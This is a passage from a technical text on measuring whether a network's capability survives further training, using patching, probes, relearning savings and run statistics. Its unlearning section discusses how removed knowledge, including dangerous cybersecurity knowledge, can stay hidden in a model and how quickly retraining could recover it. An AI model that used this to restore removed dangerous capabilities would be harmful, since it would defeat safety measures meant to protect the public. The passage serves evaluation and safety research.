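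Evidence from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge, supports the same conclusion. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how easily removed knowledge would return after a little more training. They compared weight distance with a score that is high when the changes from unlearning fall on weights that matter more for the removed knowledge than for the knowledge to be kept. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. Six of the models came from the team's own method, which follows the same principle as the score. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

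Distance is sometimes useful. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audited released image classifiers and compared distance with shifts in accuracy on the data the models were meant to forget. The correlation was significantly positive in four of nine model families, all trained on CIFAR-10. The paper found no such relationship in its main set, trained on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. If distance has already proved informative for the same architecture and data, a tester could use it to decide which checkpoints to examine first.

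Comparing a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning may predict forgetting better than measuring changes in its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested several possible predictors of forgetting, including the size of the weight changes, and found that no measure based on weights was consistently reliable. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models.

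*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* seems to contradict this, because its reinforcement-learning model forgot less despite having the larger KL divergence. But the paper measured the divergence on the old tasks, so it didn't test the same prediction. KL divergence describes the model's outputs and can't show which mechanism produced them.

### Mechanisms that move or have a backup

The strongest reason to be cautious about all these metrics is that a mechanism can change without any loss to the user. Senthil Kumar deliberately changed mechanisms in eight language models with up to 4 billion weights. The procedure repeatedly patched the connections that mattered least to one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. It then trained a small adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. It kept a change only if accuracy on the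 behaviour dropped by no more than 5 points and general language prediction got no more than 5% worse.

The resulting circuits were smaller than those found in the unchanged models in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the training had changed how the models could carry out the behaviour. A tester who counted the old connections that were still important might have reported severe damage. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim for such a change, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

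When the old circuit stops working but the answers stay right, the tester should therefore search the later model again, comparing what the components do rather than where they are. If patching some other component of the adding network now changes 72 to 62, the network still computes a carry. If no component has this effect but the sums are still right, the network may have switched to a memorised table. The tester can check this with sums too long for the table.

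A backup creates the opposite problem, because removing one copy of a mechanism has no visible effect while the other still works. Llama may have had a backup, since it still produced refusals after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado deleted the refusal direction. To detect a backup, the tester has to remove components together as well as separately. A circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, so testing them all is feasible. A circuit with 400 connections has 79,800 pairs and far too many subsets to test. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 small circuits and found that 8 of the circuits still contained connections the model didn't need.

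Circuit discovery also adds uncertainty. Senthil Kumar cites earlier findings that the result depends on the data, the ablation method and how importance is estimated, and that several different circuits can be equally faithful to one model. Li and colleagues measured part of this instability in GPT-2 Small. They replaced the words that expressed a sentiment with a placeholder, then repeated the analysis with other placeholders. The new rankings of the connections correlated at only 0.71 to 0.72 with the original ranking, although the model was the same. They regard this as strong agreement, and it may be enough for finding broadly important components. But a tester who changed the placeholder between checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.7 would have no evidence that the mechanism had changed.

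Circuit searches have a noise floor, just as behavioural scores do. To estimate it, the tester can run the search twice on the handoff checkpoint with different prompts and random seeds. If the two circuits share 70% of their heads, a 68% overlap at a later checkpoint is little evidence that the mechanism has changed. Testing the same fixed circuit at every checkpoint avoids this variation, but it will miss a mechanism that has moved to another part of the model.

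Model size is the hardest limitation to overcome. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss because they had reconstructed nearly the whole algorithm of a one-layer network, which took a lot of manual work. They warn that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. Truong also used one-layer networks, and the fingerprint described only the networks' input vectors. In larger models, Li and colleagues could rank the important connections but had no formula for what those connections compute together.

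For a large model, tracking one narrow step may work better than trying to score the whole capability. To swap the carry signal between two addition prompts, for example, the tester needs a hypothesis about where that signal is, but not an explanation of how the network adds. If the swap changes the answer as predicted at the handoff and at every later checkpoint, the model is still using that signal on those prompts.

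## Telling a hidden capability from a lost one

Suppose that after further training the adding network answers 27 + 45 with 62 and fails nearly every other sum that needs a carry. It may have lost the ability to carry, or it may still have it in a form that no longer affects the answer. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, so the tester needs other evidence. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, tests whether those activations still contain the information needed for the right answer. The tester can also retrain the network and measure how quickly it relearns to carry.

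A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching. Retraining can show that the earlier learning still reduces the amount of later training needed, but it doesn't show what survived or where. Both probing and retraining need a comparison with a model that never had the capability.

### Training a probe

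To train a probe for the carry, the tester runs a set of sums through the network, records the activations at one layer, and labels each sum "carry" or "no carry". If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for the sum $x$, a *linear probe* predicts the label $y$ with

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(W h(x) + b\right)$$

where the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new sums.

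Testers usually prefer linear probes because such probes can do little computation of their own, but even a linear probe can do some of the computation that the tester wants to attribute to the network. Suppose the activations encode only the units digits of the two numbers being added, with a separate hidden unit for each possible value of each digit. Even if the network never learned to add, the probe can predict every carry correctly by weighting each digit by its value, adding the two weights, and checking whether the total is at least 10.

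The last digit of the sum is a better target. It returns to 0 after 9, so no linear probe on a list of the two digits can get it right for all 100 pairs. If a linear probe on the network's activations can, the network must have done some of the computation.

### Controls for a probe

Three controls help to separate what the network learned from what the probe can work out or memorise by itself:

- An *untrained network* has the same architecture but random weights. Random layers still pass on much of their input, so this control shows how well the probe can do without any learning in the network.
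- *Shuffled labels* show how much the probe can memorise. The tester gives each pair of digits a random label, keeps it wherever the pair appears, and trains a second probe on these labels. The labels have nothing to do with carrying, so any accuracy above chance comes from memorising pairs.
- A *never-taught model*, such as a twin that trained on unrelated data before the same later training, shows how much the probe could find anyway.

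The never-taught model matters most after later training, because that training may itself add useful information. Let $P_0$ and $P_t$ be the probe's accuracy at the handoff and at a later checkpoint, and let $P_0^{\text{never}}$ and $P_t^{\text{never}}$ be its accuracy in the never-taught model at the same stages. The share of the probe's advantage that remains is

$$\frac{P_t - P_t^{\text{never}}}{P_0 - P_0^{\text{never}}}$$

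Suppose probe accuracy falls from 90% to 75% in the trained model but rises from 50% to 70% in the never-taught model. The trained model's advantage has shrunk from 40 points to 5, so only 12.5% of it remains. Dividing 75 by 90 leaves out the control and suggests that the model kept 83% of the information.

### The dispute over what a probe shows

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues used linear probes on a network's intermediate layers to argue that the network can keep information about a task after its accuracy on the task has collapsed. According to Trivedi and Melwani's *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), Van de Ven and colleagues objected that a successful probe doesn't straightforwardly show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. The objection is reasonable because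 the tester trains the probe on the old task, so the probe may be learning that task afresh from general-purpose features.

Trivedi and Melwani ran further tests to answer the objection. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes from the CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. A linear probe on the network's last block of layers still reached 46.8% on that task, down from 61.6% before training on the other nine. They then tried a *classifier reset*, which freezes the rest of the network and trains a new output layer on images from the old task. This brought accuracy back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. They concluded that forgetting happens mainly because the output layer can no longer use information the earlier layers still hold.

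Trivedi and Melwani's reset and probing tests are nearly the same measurement, because a new linear output layer on a frozen network is itself a linear probe, though they present the reset as the stronger test. They also report that the checkpoints saved after each task still reach their original accuracy, but this isn't evidence about the final network, because the weights in a saved file can't change.

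Trivedi and Melwani's results from the early layers support van de Ven and colleagues' objection. After all ten tasks, a probe on the first block of layers reached 66.7% on the first task, while the network itself had reached only 54.8% just after learning it. General visual features were apparently enough for the probe to learn the task well. A network trained only on the other nine tasks might also have such features, but Trivedi and Melwani report no comparison with one. If a probe on that network's last block reached 45%, almost none of the 46.8% would be evidence of memory, but if it reached 20%, more than half would be.

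The drop to zero may also exaggerate the contrast with the probe. Random guesses among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the network was probably choosing among all 100 classes and always picking a newer one. The tester could check this by restricting the unchanged network's choices to the ten old classes, which requires no training and so can't teach the network anything.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, avoided training a new readout. They fitted a readout to the network's features just after it had learned a task and left this readout unchanged. After later training, they fitted a linear map from the new features $h_{t+s}$ back to the old ones $h_t$, using training images from the old task:

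$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h_{t+s}(x) + b - h_t(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the number of tasks learned since. If the old readout works again on test images after this *linear realignment*, later training has rearranged the information without destroying it. In one experiment, a network learned five classes from CIFAR-10 and then another five, and its accuracy on the first five fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. Realignment restored most of the accuracy that the old readout had lost. In a sequence of ten tasks, realignment recovered less as the network learned more tasks, except with a training method that held the network's old outputs nearly constant. A nonlinear map gave no significant improvement.

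Realignment gives stronger evidence than the reset because the readout can't adapt to the new features. But the map is fitted to the old network's features, which already separate the classes, so fitting it supplies some of the old knowledge. To measure how much, the tester would have to fit the same map to a network that never learned the old task.

Filus and colleagues also looked for patterns that had disappeared, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's features into more specific visual patterns. They found none that were completely lost. This result is weak because they counted a pattern as lost only if a classifier never identified it correctly in the test images.

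Luo and colleagues designed a probe that can't learn the missing knowledge from its own training data. They trained it to name a symbol of their artificial grammar from sequences that contained only the expansions kept in later training. They then tested it on sequences that contained a deleted expansion. The probe could succeed only if the network still represented the deleted expansion the same way as the kept expansions of that symbol. The probe's accuracy stayed near 100% long after the network stopped producing the deleted expansions.

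A tester could adapt this design to the pronoun rule by training a probe to separate "the girl" from "the boy" and testing it on "Sue" and "Tom". Success would show that the model still groups "Sue" with other feminine words. The tester would still need to compare the result with that of a model never taught the rule, since the tested model may have learned this grouping from other text.

### What retraining saves

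Psychologists have measured memory by relearning since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in the nineteenth century. People often relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they can't recall it, and the difference is called *savings*. For a network, let $N_{\text{taught}}(q)$ be the number of updates that the model with the lost capability needs to reach a score $q$, and let $N_{\text{never}}(q)$ be the number for a never-taught control. Then

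$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{taught}}(q)}{N_{\text{never}}(q)}$$

Savings of 90% mean the first model needs a tenth as much training as the control. Savings of zero mean the earlier learning no longer helps, and negative savings mean the model learns more slowly than the control.

A tester who can afford only a few updates can measure the share of the lost gap that they close. If accuracy was $A_0$ at the handoff, fell to $A_t$, and is $A_{t,k}$ after $k$ updates of retraining, the share is

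$$\frac{A_{t,k} - A_t}{A_0 - A_t}$$

Sheikh's drilled model closed 96% of its gap in five updates after the instruction stress test. Interpreting this number also requires a control, which is a model that was never taught the skill and gets the same five updates. Suppose a trained model falls from 90% to 20% and returns to 80% after five updates, closing 86% of the gap. If the control goes from 20% to 24%, the earlier training explains nearly all of the recovery. If the control goes from 20% to 78%, the skill can be learned quickly, and the recovery shows almost nothing about what the trained model kept.

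The two models need the same examples in the same order, the same learning rate and a reset optimizer. They should also start from similar scores, because the same number of updates may raise a score more from 20% than from 60%.

The retraining data can also produce the recovery by teaching the skill again. With arbitrary facts, the tester can prevent this by retraining on some facts and testing others, since one person's home town can't be inferred from another's. Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of 128 old facts into the later training of a small two-layer network. Accuracy on the other 112 fell to a low of 50%, compared with 17% without the mixing. The 16 facts contained none of the answers to the other 112, so the network must have kept those answers.

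A rule is harder to test this way because a network can learn it from some examples and apply it to others. A network that learns to carry from 27 + 45 may then solve 38 + 56, even if it had never known how to carry before. The tester should therefore use few examples and compare the network with a control that was never taught the rule. Another option is to retrain on related material that doesn't contain the rule, such as sums without a carry. Recovery would be strong evidence that the rule had survived, but a failure to recover would be only weak evidence that it was lost.

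### Matching the control to the question

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built an unusually careful control for individual facts. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of someone called Myrorak is zoridium, and trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on different texts about them:

- The *learned* version read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
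- The *control* version read another fact about Myrorak and read that somebody else's element is zoridium, so it knew both names but not the connection.
- The *wrong-answer* version read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated the facts through these roles so that an unusually easy fact could not favour one version. Zhou then trained all the versions on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 updates, Zhou taught the original fact to a separate copy of each version and tested each copy with differently worded questions.

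Each fact had eight possible answers. Zhou measured the log-odds of the right one and averaged the gain since the start of relearning over checks at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. For fact $i$, call this average $\bar g_i$. The advantage from having learned the fact before is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar g_i^{\,\text{learned}} - \bar g_i^{\,\text{control}}\right)$$

On the 192 facts reserved for the final test, $S$ averaged 0.177 nats, so relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large as in the control. The advantage was positive in all three runs, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The wrong-answer version had no measurable advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But learning a wrong answer may have slowed that version's relearning and hidden a benefit from the practice.

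Relearning a fact took only slightly less training than learning a new one. Facts the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn, and facts it had learned before took about 0.69 fewer updates, or 18% less. The advantage had nearly disappeared by the sixteenth update. Zhou had to interpolate the learning times because there was no check between two and four updates.

The forgetting was also only partial. Before relearning began, the learned version still led the control by about 0.4 nats, more than twice the size of $S$. Zhou adjusted for this lead in two ways and the advantage remained, though both adjustments partly depend on having comparable facts at similar starting levels. A harsher procedure nearly removed the lead, but it did so by reducing both versions to guessing, and it ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Zhou excluded it because comparing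 two broken models can't measure memory.

Zhou had planned to wait until the learned and control versions behaved alike, meaning that their answer distributions were no more than 0.03 apart. This limit turned out to be impossible to meet, since even two models with the same history but different random seeds were 0.040 apart. A tester who wants a behaviourally matched control should measure the distance between seeds before setting the limit.

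The conclusion of a larger experiment by Luo and colleagues depends on which control the reader chooses. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on mixed English and French, then on English alone. After varying amounts of English-only training, they switched back to the mixed text and measured how well the model predicted French.

| Model at the start of retraining | How quickly its French improved |
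|---|---|
| Bilingual, after 100 updates on English | Almost at once |
| Bilingual, after 1,000 updates or more | Much more slowly, nearly as slowly as the English-only model |
| Trained only on English | Slowly, but faster than from random weights |
| Random weights | Most slowly |

After 1,000 updates on English, the bilingual model still seems to have kept a lot compared with random weights, but very little that is specific to French compared with the English-only model. Knowing English already helps considerably in learning French, so the English-only model is the better control for testing whether French survived. In the terms used here, French was suppressed after 100 updates and nearly erased after 1,000.

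Another measurement supports this reading. Luo and colleagues replaced the sentences before a French sentence with unrelated French ones and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Before the slow decline began, a coherent French context helped the model as much as a coherent English one. By the end, it helped hardly more than it helped a model that had never read French. The main weakness is that the English training was run only once.

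### When probes and retraining disagree

Luo and colleagues also retrained their grammar networks on the full grammar and counted the updates until the deleted expansions returned to nearly their original frequency. They compared this with training the same architecture from random weights. Level 1 rules produce pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the level 4 rule joins the two halves of a whole sequence.

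| Rules | After moderate later training | After the longest later training |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Slower than from random weights | Slower |
| Levels 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| Level 4 | Faster | Still faster |

The level 1 result shows that negative savings don't prove that the information is gone, which is a problem for any definition of erasure based on relearning time. After moderate training, the probe showed that the network still represented the deleted expansions normally, yet it took longer to start producing them again than a random network took to learn them. The fine-tuned network first had to unlearn a tendency to avoid them, which the random network didn't have.

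Relearning also began to take longer while probe accuracy was still near 100%. Continued training kept making the deleted expansions less probable, so relearning had to raise their probability further, even though the internal representation had barely changed.

A randomly initialized network is a doubtful control here, for the same reason as in the French experiment. It has to learn the whole grammar, while the fine-tuned network already knows the kept half, so the fine-tuned network's savings look too large. A network trained from the start on only the kept expansions would be a fairer control, because it would know the same half of the grammar and would also have learned not to produce the rest. This relearning experiment used a single seed, so the exact times are uncertain.

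### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, an earlier study of small models with known abilities, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves a capability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over it. Their evidence was that a little further training on a related task revived abilities that had seemed lost. Zheng and colleagues (2025) later gave the name *spurious forgetting* to losses that brief training on a few old examples can undo.

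Palit and colleagues found a form of spurious forgetting that reversed without any old examples. They trained a transformer on new biographies whose answers all came from one half of the possible answers, and its recall of old facts with answers in the other half fell as low as 12%. But when they compared only the answers in that other half, the right one still ranked first for 86% of the facts. The model still connected most of the people to the right answers, but it now preferred answers from the half used in the new training.

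To confirm this, they split the change in the model's scores $z_a$ for old fact $a$ into a part common to all old facts of the same type and a part specific to that fact:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Subtracting the common part $c(t)$ restored recall almost completely. This is better evidence of a hidden capability than a trained probe would give, because the correction is the same for every person. It can shift the model's preference from one half of the answers to the other, but it can't supply a particular person's home town.

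As training on the new facts continued, the common change shrank and many of the old answers returned. But the changes specific to each fact kept growing and slowly destroyed some of the old knowledge. After 500 steps, the share of right answers ranked first within their half had fallen from 86% to 83%.

A low score that never recovers doesn't prove erasure either. Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that had already learned many facts about the world. They trained some copies on facts about invented people, with answers assigned at random, and others on the manufacturers of real products, where the type of product hints at the answer. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only in the copies trained on invented people.

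The knowledge had mostly survived in the other copies too. When Palit and colleagues removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also reduced recall of the new facts, so it might simply have undone some of the training. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new facts.

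Palit et al. and Luo et al. both describe a quick loss of access followed by slower damage. One paper attributes the slower damage to the accumulated side effects of individual new facts, and the other to random drift of the weights. Neither paper gives a number of updates after which a hidden capability is usually gone. Palit et al. didn't report relearning times for the trained language models, so their results show that much of the knowledge survived but not how much retraining it would save.

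### Machine unlearning

Developers who use machine unlearning hope that none of the private data or dangerous knowledge survives. They can use the same tests as someone who wants a capability to persist, but the burden of proof is different. One successful recovery is enough to show that the knowledge is still there, but if an attempt fails, they have learned only that this method didn't work.

The strictest standard, exact unlearning, is a version of the never-taught control. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes it as finding a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted information. Training such a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers often accept a model that no longer produces the information. The paper argues that existing tests can't determine whether that model still contains it.

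Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports that standard tests suggested models had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and prompts gave a different result. A tester who uses only the original questions may therefore be measuring how well the model has learned to avoid answering them.

Changing the prompt can also fail to reveal a capability that the model still has. When Luo and colleagues began a sequence with deleted expansions, their network still finished it with kept ones, even though it could interpret the deleted ones correctly.

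A study by two Anthropic researchers examined the models' answer probabilities instead. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, they tested 23 models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. The knowledge appeared almost gone on standard tests. But 14 of the models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could once answer. In some cases unlearning interfered with forming the answer, and in others it suppressed the answer in the last stages of processing.

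How much knowledge this implies depends on how well a model could do by guessing. A model that knew nothing would rank the right answer first on about a quarter of four-option questions. A model that was never taught the material might do better, because general knowledge is often enough to rule out some options. "Most questions" is well above a quarter, but the baseline to subtract is the never-taught model's score. The researchers limit their conclusion to the models and methods they studied, and don't claim that complete removal is impossible.

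Such evidence seems more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether a single fact will return. Zhou cites research by Song and colleagues in which measures of how accessible knowledge was inside a model predicted recovery across models but did not reliably predict which facts would return. Zhou also cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a capable model to behave like one that had never learned the capability. The trained model still recovered the capability faster than the never-taught model. Matching a never-taught model's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that unlearning has worked.

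### Does a hidden capability matter?

For someone who only uses a model, a hidden capability is no more useful than a lost one. If a shop's model gets totals wrong, it doesn't help the shop that a probe can find the carried digit inside the model. On this view, only behaviour counts, and internal measurements may even mislead a buyer into thinking that a failing model is nearly good enough. Filus and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that when a standard linear readout can no longer recover some information, the result can be functionally equivalent to forgetting, whatever remains in the network.

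The argument is weaker for someone who can change the model. A developer who finds a suppressed skill may be able to restore it with a few examples instead of repeating the original training. The benefit varies greatly. Soon after the switch to English, bilingual models regained French almost at once, but Zhou's facts needed about three updates instead of four. That 18% reduction is more than nothing but not "far less training", so it falls between "suppressed" and "erased" as defined here, and the tester should report the number instead of choosing a label.

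When a developer has removed a capability for safety, the number of updates needed to recover it is as important as the savings. Savings show whether the removal worked, but the protection it gives depends on the number of updates. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 100,000 updates to learn from nothing, and savings of 90% reduce this to 10,000. Another skill takes 50 updates to learn and has no savings. The first skill is only suppressed and the second is erased, yet the second is far easier to obtain.

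That protection also depends on whether outsiders can train the model. If they can only send it questions, they can't recover a capability that returns only after retraining, so the relevant tests are those with varied questions. Once the developer releases the weights or offers fine-tuning, the amount of retraining needed to recover the capability matters too.

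## Combining the measurements into a verdict

A test score, a patching experiment, a probe and a retraining run measure different things, so a tester has to combine them to reach a verdict. The following example does this for one model, using invented numbers.

### A worked example

A developer teaches a small language model to add, then gives it 3,000 updates of instruction tuning on data that contain no sums. Only 4% of the sums in the original teaching data need a carry. The tester wants to know whether the model still carries afterwards, and prepares five tests:

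- 1,000 in-domain sums.
- 200 conflict items, which need a carry from the units to the tens, each with an agree partner of the same length that needs no carry.
- A swap. At the handoff, the tester finds a component that signals the carry. For each conflict item, they insert that component's output from the agree partner and check whether a right answer changes to the answer without the carry.
- A linear probe for the tens digit of the correct sum, scored on the conflict items.
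- Retraining on sums with carries until the model gets 80% of the conflict items right.

The probe and the retraining need a control model that can add but never learned to carry. Here, the control is a copy of the original model that was trained on the same number of sums, none with a carry, and then went through the same instruction tuning.

| | Handoff | 300 updates | 1,000 updates | 3,000 updates |
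|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Agree accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Conflict accuracy | 90% | 89% | 41% | 5% |
| Conflict answers changed by swapping the original carry signal | 86% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Conflict answers changed by swapping the best component in a new search | 86% | 84% | 36% | 3% |
| Probe accuracy (control in brackets) | 92% (32%) | 91% (33%) | 80% (35%) | 66% (36%) |
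| Updates needed to regain 80% on conflict items (control in brackets) | – | – | 20 (400) | 40 (400) |

*In-domain accuracy* falls by only 3.4 points. A developer who saw nothing else might release the model.

*Agree accuracy* doesn't change, so the model can still parse the questions, add digits and answer in the expected format. A general breakdown therefore can't explain the other results.

*Conflict accuracy* is 90% at the handoff. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of items:

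$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

The drop to 89% after 300 updates is therefore no evidence of a change, but the drops to 41% and 5% are far too large to come from the choice of items. At the last checkpoint, 183 of the 190 wrong answers are exactly the answers you get by dropping the carry.

*The swaps* show that the mechanism moved before the behaviour changed. After 300 updates the original component has little effect, but another component has almost as much effect as the original once had, so the model still computes a carry and uses it. The tester should choose the new component on one set of sums and score it on another. At the last checkpoint the model gets only ten conflict items right, which leaves the swap almost nothing to change, so the tester can't conclude from the 3% that the carry signal has gone.

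*The probe's* advantage over the control shrinks from 60 points to 30, so half of it remains after 3,000 updates.

*Retraining* takes 40 updates, against 400 for the control, a saving of 90%. The control already knew how to add without carrying, so the saving comes from having learned to carry.

After 300 updates, the rule is intact, although the model computes it somewhere else. After 1,000, it is partly displaced. After 3,000, a shortcut has displaced it, and the rule is suppressed rather than erased. Both terms can apply at once because "displaced" describes how the model answers now and "suppressed" describes how little training it would need to relearn the rule.

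### From patterns to verdicts

Other patterns of results lead to other verdicts. In the table, "high" and "low" mean above and below thresholds the tester set in advance.

| Conflict | Agree | Other results | Verdict | Test that would settle a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Swapping the original signal changes the answers | Intact | More training runs |
| High | High | Only swapping a different component changes them | Intact, but moved | Repeat the search on the handoff model to see how much its results vary |
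| High | High | No swap has an effect, and the model now fails longer sums that it solved at the handoff | Replaced | Sums on which a memorised table and the rule give different answers |
| High | High | No swap has an effect, and the model still solves longer sums | Undecided | Patch components together to find a backup |
| Low | High | Wrong answers match a shortcut | Displaced | Retraining with a control, to tell whether the rule is also suppressed or erased |
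| Low | Either | Relearning is much faster than in the control | Suppressed | Retraining on related material that doesn't contain the rule |
| Low | Either | Relearning is no faster, and the probe does no better than in the control | Erased, as far as the tests go | Other prompts and other retraining data |
| Low | Either | Relearning is no faster, but the probe beats the control | Undecided | Check whether the model first has to unlearn a habit of avoiding the answer |
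| Low | Low | No retraining yet | Undecided | A second answer format and unrelated skills, then retraining |
| High | Low | The model carries where it shouldn't | Undecided | New items that mix both kinds of sum |

### When the measurements disagree

High conflict accuracy with a changed circuit is probably common. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The key to the cabinet" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). The model's accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at step 143,000, the end of training. Two attention heads carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural early on, and a different head carried it later. But 18 of the 21 neurons that mattered most at step 18,000 were still among the most important at the end. A tester would therefore have reported a new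 mechanism if they tracked heads, but mostly the old one if they tracked neurons.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of a swap on a continuous scale, which registers partial effects that a count of changed answers misses. Let $G_b$ be the log-odds of "is" over "are" after "The key to the cabinet", $G_s$ the same log-odds after "The keys to the cabinet", and $G_{\text{swap}}$ the log-odds when the model reads the first sentence but one component has its output from the second. The component's *sufficiency* is

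$$\frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

It is 1 if swapping that component has the same effect as changing the subject.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found even more turnover in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on program code. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, Wilam listed the 5% of neurons that responded most to it. These lists were still changing after two trillion tokens, although the model's loss on the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it had levelled off within the first 4% of training. At the end of training, removing the neurons on the latest lists raised that loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random ones. Removing the neurons listed at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more, which Wilam couldn't distinguish from no effect. A probe could still identify the elements almost perfectly.

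Both models were still in their original training, so a circuit can change this much without a switch to a new kind of training. If conflict accuracy is high and the tester can find a working replacement for the old components, the verdict should be "intact".

Part of a mechanism can also return without the behaviour. When Li and Sreedhar tried to restore the pronoun rule by adding examples, one dose roughly doubled the damage from removing the model's main pronoun head, but the model still chose the wrong pronoun, so for a user the rule is still lost. The partial recovery is a reason to try retraining, but it can't replace a retraining result.

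Two attempts at recovery can also disagree, in which case the successful one should decide the verdict. When Sheikh prompted the drilled model with "Wait", the result met the criterion Sheikh had registered for lost competence. Retraining the model then met the criterion for suppression, which was closing three-quarters of the gap within five updates.

### Test items and training runs

The standard error of 2.1 points covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items, and it can understate even that. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test, and sums built from a few templates could cause the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that standard error formulas like this one usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, a model that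 gets every item right has a standard error of zero, even on a test of five items.

Training the model again would also give a different result, because the random starting weights and the order of the data would change. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of variation. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, $v$ the variance from the choice of items, and each of $n$ runs has its own items, the average score has variance

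$$\frac{\sigma^2 + v}{n}$$

Suppose conflict accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. One run with 200 items gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Increasing the test to 2,000 items only reduces this to 8.0, but five runs with 200 items each reduce it to 3.7. If all the runs share the same items, as they usually do, the error from the choice of items doesn't shrink with more runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large differences between runs, nominal 95% confidence intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time.

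The number of runs also limits what a tester can conclude when every run keeps the capability. If each run keeps it with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all keep it with probability $p^n$. Setting $p^n$ to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the lower bound on the survival rate at 95% confidence, $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Runs, all of which survive | Lower bound on the survival rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
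| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three perfect runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that loses the capability more than half the time. Runs that stopped early don't count as survivors, just as they don't in a Kaplan-Meier estimate. Several checkpoints from one run don't count as several runs, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run.

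Which stage the tester repeats also matters. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on relations between cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from both. The models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on those angles ranged from 7% to 50%. For seven of the models, repeating only the fine-tuning usually changed the result much less. In the worked example, instruction-tuning one handoff model ten times would show how durable that model is, but to learn about the teaching recipe, the developer would have to repeat the teaching too.

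Results may fall into groups instead of clustering around an average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, two of which scored near 76 and one 68.7, so their average of about 74 matches none of them. The runs barely differed in reasoning length or in whether they reasoned in Greek, so the variation between runs has to be estimated separately for each metric.

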